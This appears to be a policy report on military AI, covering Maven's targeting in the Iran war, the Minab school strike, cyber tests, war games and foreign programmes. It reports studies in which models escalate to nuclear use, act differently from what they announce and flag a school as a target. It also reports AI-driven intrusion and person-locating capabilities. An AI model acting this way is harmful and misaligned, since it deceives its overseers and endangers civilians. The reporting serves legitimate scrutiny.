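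After the strike, the same screen shows footage of the result. The footage is useful for checking whether the missile hit the chosen building, but it is a poor check on whether that building should have been chosen, because a ruined barracks and a ruined school can look much the same from above.

Little public evidence supports the large speed gains claimed for Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But an exercise is easier than a war because its planners control much of the data. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models make it another five times faster, but no published measurement supports either number.

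### The war with Iran

Officials have confirmed that Maven played a large part in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Stanley said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Senior officials said that it identified high-priority targets and helped to choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that AI tools quickly lowered the classification of secret intelligence so that drone operators could see it, as National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* reports.

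The totals are fairly firm, although officials and reporters may be counting different things. Stanley cited 13,000 targets, while Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reported 13,000 airstrikes, and a single target can take several strikes. Either count averages about 340 a day. This is consistent with a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks, quoted in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The first 24 hours had more than 1,000 targets.

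It is less certain how much of this speed came from AI. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a much smaller gain. The number of aircraft and missiles within reach also limits how many targets a force can hit in a day, whatever software it has.

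Admiral Charles Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had reduced work that took hours or days to seconds. That is plausible for searching imagery or comparing lists, but less so for a whole strike, which a commander still has to approve. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Without their records, outsiders cannot tell how many of Maven's suggestions were wrong or how many real targets it found that people would have missed.

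Claude's role is known mainly from press reports. Anthropic almost certainly supplied the language model inside Maven, since Emil Michael himself complained that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor. Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the attack on Iran, even though Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on the Guardian and the Washington Post, calls the war the first large-scale use of advanced generative AI in combat.

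Accounts conflict on what Claude did. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Forecast International relies on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who describes Claude as a layer that coordinates other parts of the system and does not recommend targets directly. The second account fits Maven's design better, because Maven's detection and data software is older than any language model in it. But Forecast International admits that its picture of Maven is partly speculative.

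### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while other sources give totals above 170. The New York Times reported that a military investigation had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible. By mid-July the Pentagon had still made no official statement, according to Opinio Juris.

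The best-documented cause is an outdated record. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and a fence separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises what the Los Angeles Times learned about the investigation. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It still described the school as a naval facility, so a no-strike list could not protect it.

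A staff without AI could have made the same mistake from the same record. Klare considers AI's role in the strike unclear, and the reported findings concern data and checking, not a model's output. Speed may still have contributed. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether Central Command used it here. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but an optional check is an obvious place to save time when a headquarters is preparing a thousand targets for one day.

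Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once directed Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. Some targeting experts think more automation would help, because software could compare the target list with public maps and flag a school for a person to check. They are probably right about this case, but someone would have to connect the databases first, and the replacement for the old database is years behind schedule.

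A commander also can't rely on a newer model to catch such errors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of simulated trials run by the testing company Vals AI. The trials are not evidence about the strike, because the model is newer than any the military could have used in February and some of the simulations resembled a video game.

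### Whether people question the software

The Pentagon usually answers concerns about such errors by saying that a human makes the decision. That protects civilians only if the human is able and willing to disagree with the software. Kane and Chaudhry describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, as well documented in research on how people and machines work together. They expect language models to encourage it because the models present ranked targets and precise coordinates in articulate prose.

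Maven's users have trusted it both too little and too much. The first special operators who received it in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. In Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that two of the three men inside died and the third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

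In Syria, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not establish who was in it, and the commander had little time to find out. Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there. This is weaker evidence because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven supported, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from the effects of other changes in the campaign.

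High tempo makes disagreement harder. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once and had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war, so no single officer had to judge them at that rate. But early preparation helps only if someone rechecks the old entries, and in Minab nobody corrected the record. Forecast International argues that a human's formal approval makes little difference once staff cannot realistically retrace how a target reached the list.

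Some of the caution comes from inside the armed forces. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops must be very careful about using AI in lethal operations. Hindustan Times' *AI vs humans in battlefield* quotes him as saying that he can imagine AI determining targets in the future, but that people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Hegseth's January memo does not require such proof of reliability before the military delegates more decisions.

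Melissa Johnson, the command's top acquisition official, gave the common reply that AI enhances operators' judgement rather than replaces it. Cukor's figures support her. If people once spent 97% of their time gathering data, software that gathers it for them can free a lot of time for thought. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by National Herald, says commanders have their own reasons to be careful, because they want to avoid friendly fire and civilian deaths.

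Johnson's argument depends on whether a headquarters uses the time it saves to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets. Officials have mostly praised striking more targets, as when Stanley presented 13,000 targets in 38 days as an example of "using AI at scale". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that as AI tools become routine, armed forces risk giving up human consideration for speed. The Pentagon could measure this directly by placing known errors among the suggested targets in an exercise and counting how many the officers catch at a slow pace and at a fast one.

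### Cyber operations

In cyber operations, a model can do much more of the work itself. The main American example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic has offered only to selected organisations because it is so good at finding software flaws. One user is the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks.

Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, describes a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. According to an anonymous official, the model found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing on 11 June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General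 Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA. The NSA declined to comment. The official's narrower account is safer to rely on.

The NSA also appears to be testing Mythos for offensive use. Hindustan Times, summarising the New York Times, reports that the agency is experimenting with it to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the agency. It is unclear whether they or the model take part in live operations, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. The trials continued while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic from its other work. A recently departed official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

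Public tests provide firmer numbers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far models get in simulated company networks without human help. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one 32-step simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for a harder network called Zero Energy, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected part of the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

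The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and had no human defenders, cloud services or real users, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

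Some of these caveats matter less for a state. An intelligence agency may be able to obtain a model without the public safeguards, and it has specialists who can help where the model gets stuck. AISI did not measure how much a model adds to a skilled human team, which would be more useful for armed forces to know.

### Locating people and guiding drones

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of the company's models on two kinds of task: locating people from what they post online, which comes earlier in an attack, and writing flight software for simulated drones, which comes later.

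The models were good at locating people. Mythos Preview guessed where 6,000 social media photographs had been taken, with a median error of 37 kilometres. The best players of an online geography game had a median error of 151 kilometres, although they worked from different images. In another test, six models tried to find the homes of 1,697 social media users from a week of their posts. At least one of the six placed 8% of the users within a kilometre of their homes. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse a collection of posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. The company generated those posts artificially, so real ones might be harder to analyse.

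The drone results were much more uneven. Flight software written by Claude Opus 5, the best model in this test, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of simulated launches. The rate fell to 47% when the car was moving and to 8% when its colour blended into the background. No model succeeded consistently against vehicles that were camouflaged, evading or among decoys. Those conditions are normal on a battlefield, because people who expect an attack try to hide.

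Anthropic calls the results a lower bound, since the models had no human partner and no real hardware to learn from. The company has a stake in the findings because it sells the models and uses the results to argue for safeguards and for keeping advanced chips from China. However, the drone figures do little to promote its models, which makes them easier to believe. They suggest that general-purpose models are currently more useful to intelligence analysts than to weapons engineers.

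### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Political and military leaders may also ask a model how to respond to an opponent in a crisis. Researchers have studied this with war games. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, and the models acted significantly more aggressively than the experts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne summarises both studies and objects that such war games are usually too short or too simple to show how reputation and trust develop.

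Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident rule occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

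| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Used nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% of games | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% of games | 7% |

In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

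GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline it was restrained, and its opponents took advantage of this. When the scenario set a final turn and GPT-5.2 faced defeat, it used nuclear weapons in every game, but still described its strikes as limited to military targets.

The rules of the game explain part of the aggression. The side that escalates further in a turn gains territory, and enough territory wins the game. Nuclear fighting also wears down both sides' forces, but the players have no relatives to lose and no fear of dying. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Escalating was therefore, to some extent, good play. But the models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain all of the aggression. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither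 side went beyond nuclear signalling.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. He adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A real staff would use a model to draft options or predict an opponent's reaction, and people could reject its advice. The 95% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war.

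The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more relevant to real command because it concerns how a model's advice depends on the way a problem is presented. Testers who had run only the games without a deadline would have judged GPT-5.2 cautious, and a headquarters might then have consulted it in a crisis with hours to decide. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a related test for targeting, which counts how often models in a simulated conflict choose civilian or dual-use targets. Testers would have to run both kinds of test in slow and urgent situations and repeat them for each new model, which Hegseth's rule would give them 30 days to do.

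## Programmes in China, Europe and countries at war

American officials usually justify their hurry by pointing to China, whose armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have planned for AI in war for years. Chinese doctrine divides modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation brings in modern machines, "informatization" connects them through networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) say the PLA is working on the last two stages at once.

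The PLA's doctrine treats war as a contest between systems. The PLA wants to paralyse an opponent by striking the sensors, communication links and command posts that let the opponent's forces work together, and it wants AI to help find those weak points.

This is still partly a plan. According to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress, the PLA was still working out the theory and operational concepts in 2024 while it tried different tools. This admission is more credible because the Pentagon has an interest in stressing Chinese progress. *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية*, an article by Syria's state news agency, SANA, summarises a newer assessment by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission found that Chinese exercises in 2026 included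 AI that recognises targets and distributes fire among weapons. China also showed a drone swarm system called Atlas and a large aircraft, Jiutian, that releases smaller drones. Exercises and displays show what an army is working on, but give little evidence of how the equipment would perform under attack.

### Civilian firms in defence work

China's state-owned defence groups have struggled to develop the technology this doctrine requires. The government therefore promotes "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving technology from civilian companies and universities into the armed forces, through channels such as conferences, research funding, state laboratories and industrial parks.

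CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, but only 338 won more than one. Among these repeat winners, newer commercial suppliers won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these suppliers were founded after 2010. But state-owned enterprises and institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA were eleven of the top fifteen winners, because a few large organisations win many contracts each while many small firms win two or three.

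The PLA also asks for civilian products by name. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and algorithms from the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The PLA's own rules limit this practice, since many requests exclude companies with less than three years in business.

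### What the army asks for

The PLA often publishes a request for proposals before it awards a contract. Probasco and her co-authors collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to select and translate the documents and checked some of them by hand.

Many of the requests concerned American strengths. The PLA wanted software that recognises submarines from sonar data, tracks ships by combining several kinds of sensor, and calculates the orbits of satellites. It also wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests had little to do with direct combat, such as tools to predict social unrest from news and social media, and a "deepfake" system that would collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages and put other people's faces into videos.

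Most projects had small budgets, and many were due within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the army is running cheap experiments and expects some to fail. This is probably a good way to learn what works. The short deadlines do not prove that China buys faster than the United States, because a deadline for a prototype is not comparable to a security approval for a working network.

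The requests also show only what the army wanted, and Probasco and her co-authors could not tell whether any of the projects produced a working system. They found no requests for major weapons, and the set excludes classified documents. The army has since taken the requests offline, so other researchers cannot easily check the selection.

### DeepSeek and other open models

The PLA can easily obtain general-purpose models because China's leading AI companies release theirs with open weights. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own computers. An army can therefore use such a model on a network with no internet connection. It also doesn't need to negotiate limits on use with the developer, since the developer cannot switch off a copy running on the army's computers.

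Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that explicitly required models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. These were a tiny fraction of the notices on the platform, which publishes around 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners, 100 Trust, builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors. Reuters, in the Taipei Times (2025), also found army demand for Huawei chips but could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen.

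Newer records come from a joint investigation by the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists several of the notices:

- In October 2024, the PLA wanted to run GLM models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu, on an office network.
- In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that would support work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
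- In May 2026, it wanted four model families, including Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax, on an internal network to develop software and AI agents.
- In July 2026, it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and, in a separate notice, for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" at a cyber training range.

The tasks range from paperwork to preparation for cyberattacks, as they do at the Pentagon. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, and did not say what anyone discussed.

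Chinese military researchers have also used foreign models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges it very likely that models from Meta and OpenAI were among those used for military intelligence work. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that other researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of American models.

Chinese military experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology praise its efficiency and write that it takes about 40% less energy to train than a GPT-4-class model. That saving matters little to an army that downloads the finished model. Another Chinese paper puts DeepSeek at one-eighth the size of GPT-4, which is hard to check because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

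Sceptical experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small autonomous vehicles, and that V3, which they call more compact, sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. DeepSeek released both models at the same size, so the experts may have meant smaller versions derived from them. Defence institutes also noted that response times were unsteady and that tests used too few samples to support firm conclusions. Cheung and Lau found that even institutions that favour DeepSeek want it to pass military testing first and humans to keep authority over it.

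### Chips, data and distrust of commanders

The best-known obstacle is a shortage of advanced chips. The United States restricts their export, and Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei and Cambricon still trail Nvidia. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports the commission's finding that a significant gap in computing power remains, mainly because of these restrictions. Chinese companies have partly avoided them by renting Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. The shortage affects the training of new frontier models, which takes a very large number of advanced chips, more than military use of finished ones, since an army can run a finished model for a headquarters on far fewer chips, including Huawei's.

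A lack of good data may be harder to fix. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no recent combat footage of its own for training AI. According to SANA, Chinese researchers see the shortage of varied, real-world data as a barrier to better perception in uncrewed systems. The commission believes that Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine could provide some of the missing data.

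The last obstacle is the leadership's doubt about its own officers. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision support systems as a way to compensate for its officers' weak decision-making. Good software may help a weak commander choose better, but he is also less able to notice when it is wrong, and he has little incentive to overrule it if his superiors already doubt him.

### Whether China lags or leads

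Bresnick (2024) warned in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that it is hard to tell where either army stands. Models are easier to compare. China's best are some months behind the American ones, although the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China argue that China is no longer safely six months behind in cyber capabilities. Their evidence is a Zhipu model that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. It matters more that Zhipu published the weights, because anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

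The public record suggests that the United States is ahead in adopting military AI. China has published nothing comparable to the Pentagon's figures for GenAI.mil or its use of Maven against Iran. China could be keeping much of its adoption secret, but it would still lack combat experience with these systems. It may be ahead in the equipment that AI would control. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a consultancy's estimate that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. Total US military spending is still almost three times China's. The article's only estimate of military AI spending, more than $1.6 billion a year, comes from a 2020 study that predates the wave of language models.

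### Britain and NATO

Britain's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, recommends creating a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed services. For example, a sensor on a ship or in space could find a target, and an F-35 aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation could then attack it. The government promised more than £1 billion for the project.

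The reviewers also proposed faster purchasing, with contracts signed within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. They recommended spending at least 10% of the equipment budget on novel technology. The government had promised a detailed investment plan for autumn 2025 but had not published it by the end of the year.

Britain relies heavily on American software for military AI. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for planning and targeting. British policy since 2022 rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording lets commanders adapt their supervision to the situation, since defending a ship against incoming missiles leaves much less time than a planned air strike. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when human involvement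 was insufficient.

NATO bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs the alliance's operations. Its procurement agency signed the contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, and planned to start using the system within 30 days. NATO called this one of the fastest purchases in its history but did not publish the price. In June 2025, the allies' leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which sets a general limit of 24 months for adopting a new technology. That limit also covers hardware, so it is not directly comparable with the 30 days Hegseth set for a new model. Each member controls its own budget, so the alliance cannot enforce the limit as a ministry could.

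France relies more on domestic suppliers. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the best-known European developer of language models. The models run on infrastructure that France controls. This arrangement protects the French armed forces from a foreign supplier's decisions, but Mistral's models are weaker than the best American ones.

### Ukraine and Russia

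Both sides in Ukraine adopt new technology quickly because equipment that works one month may fail the next. The most common problem is jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, often just before impact. A guidance module can take over at that point. The operator marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and a small vision model on the drone tracks the target and steers towards it.

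Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that such modules raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her estimate does not come from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would greatly help an army short of drones and pilots. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a $50 million Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. Russia, and later Ukraine, also countered jamming without AI by fielding large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block.

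Ukraine has built institutions that help it solve problems faster. Delta, its digital map of the battlefield, combines drone video, satellite images and reports. Units upload footage of successful strikes to earn points, which they can spend on equipment in an online marketplace, so manufacturers quickly learn what soldiers want. However, the scheme may not always reward what matters most in a battle. In January 2026 Ukraine opened a secure data centre, built with Palantir, where companies can train models on battlefield data. No other European country except Russia has comparable data.

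Russia has concentrated some of its best drone crews and engineers in a unit called Rubicon, which tests tactics and spreads them to other units. Russia's most autonomous known weapon is the V2U, a small attack drone. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, using a commercial Nvidia computing module on a Chinese board. The report comes from Russia's enemy, and it is uncertain how often the drone chooses a target without help. The electronics are easier to confirm because Ukraine has recovered crashed drones. Russia officially supports human control over such weapons but opposes new binding international rules.

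### Israel

Well before the current language models existed, Israel developed software that recommends targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of its general staff, said the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a newer system produced 100 in a day. A system called Gospel suggests buildings to attack, and another, Lavender, suggests people.

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the Gaza war. They said that checks took about 20 seconds per person, mostly to confirm that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked several thousand people. The Israeli army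 denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the army has not published records that would settle the matter. In both, a human approves each target, but as with Maven, it is unclear how closely that person checks.

Israel uses American commercial AI as well. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to almost 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024, for tasks such as transcribing and translating intercepted communications. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports of mass surveillance. A foreign supplier can therefore restrain an army at war, but only in work that runs on the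 supplier's computers.

### Adoption without frontier models

| Programme | Aim | Source of models | Stated role of humans | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An "AI-first" force | Domestic frontier models | Humans make lethal decisions | Up to $200 million for each of four AI companies in 2025; no full total |
| China | "Intelligentized" warfare that offsets American strengths | Mostly domestic open-weight models | Military researchers want humans to keep authority | More than $1.6 billion a year, by a 2020 estimate |
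| Britain | A targeting web across all services by 2027 | Largely American, through contractors | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | More than £1 billion for the web |
| NATO | Faster planning and a shared picture of operations | American, through Palantir | Humans remain responsible | Price of Maven not public |
| Ukraine | Drones that resist jamming; faster targeting | Small vision models, domestic and foreign | An operator normally chooses the target | $50 million from the Pentagon for guidance kits; no full total |
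| Russia | Mass use of drones with more autonomy | Small vision models on foreign chips | Human control, without new binding rules | No public total |
| Israel | More targets, found faster | Its own systems and American commercial models | Analysts check each target | No public total |

Outside the United States, only China builds general-purpose models close to the frontier. The other countries covered here are speeding up military adoption of AI with existing models, and a pause in frontier training would not stop any of their programmes.

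A slowdown in frontier AI development would probably affect Britain and NATO most, because they get American models through contractors and would wait longer for upgrades. It would hardly change the fighting in Ukraine, where models on attack drones have to recognise vehicles using small, cheap computers. Drone makers worry more about chip supply and new kinds of jamming than about the newest version of Claude or GPT. Israel's targeting systems do not depend on frontier language models either, though its translation and transcription might improve more slowly.

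China's position is less clear because it both adopts and develops AI. In a slowdown, the PLA could keep using every model it has downloaded, but the effect on future models would depend on whether Chinese companies slowed down too. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across most tasks. If he is right, slower frontier development would suit their strategy fairly well, since the advantage would shift towards the army that makes better use of existing models.

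## The argument that slowing down means losing a race

American officials' main answer to Amodei is that China wins if the United States slows down and China does not. In September, Cameron Stanley accepted that any new technology brings risks but rejected "unilateral disarmament," according to MeriTalk. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, told Politico that staying ahead in AI is probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks, and that the country cannot lose this race, according to the Hungarian daily Népszava. In his foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, Meink tells his service to stop experimenting and use AI everywhere.

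Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, and that the large American defence budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." The day after Amodei's essay, President Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins". WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he also expected winning to help with the risks. Some Democrats share the concern about losing. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article that rejects the idea of a race.

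The argument is strongest when it treats speed as insurance. A government cannot see inside its rival's laboratories. Hurrying needlessly wastes money and gives up some safety, but slowing down while the rival pulls ahead could leave the government unable to defend itself, and it may learn this too late. A lead also helps with safety, because a country that is well ahead has time to stop and test a dangerous model.

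This argument justifies speed only if China would keep going even if the United States slowed down, a lead in models would become a military lead, a lost lead would be hard to win back, and the United States could manage the dangers along the way.

### Whether China would keep going

China intends to compete. US intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment concluded that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. In October 2025, thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Shortly afterwards, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards it, with investments of more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited this as proof that a one-sided ban would give China an enormous advantage.

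A country that refuses to fall behind may still accept a limit that also binds its rival. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, said that China will never allow any country to dominate AI. That is a reason for China to keep up with the United States, but it does not require China to race if the United States slows down. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI than about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which also suggests that China might accept a shared limit.

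Washington has not tried to test Bessent's prediction that China won't pause. In November he described a new dialogue in which the two governments are to exchange methods for testing models and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

In a laboratory experiment, falling behind in a simulated AI race pushed players towards unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous participants played rival companies for about ten rounds on average. In each round they could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had taken the most development steps at the end won. The participants could not negotiate and had no country to protect, so this is weak evidence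 about how governments would act. But it suggests that a larger American lead could make Chinese developers less careful, and an accident in China could harm Americans too.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap over the same period.

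*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes a finding by Britain's AISI that the gap in cyber skills between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. The best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave senators a higher figure.

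| Who measured | Date | What they compared | Gap |
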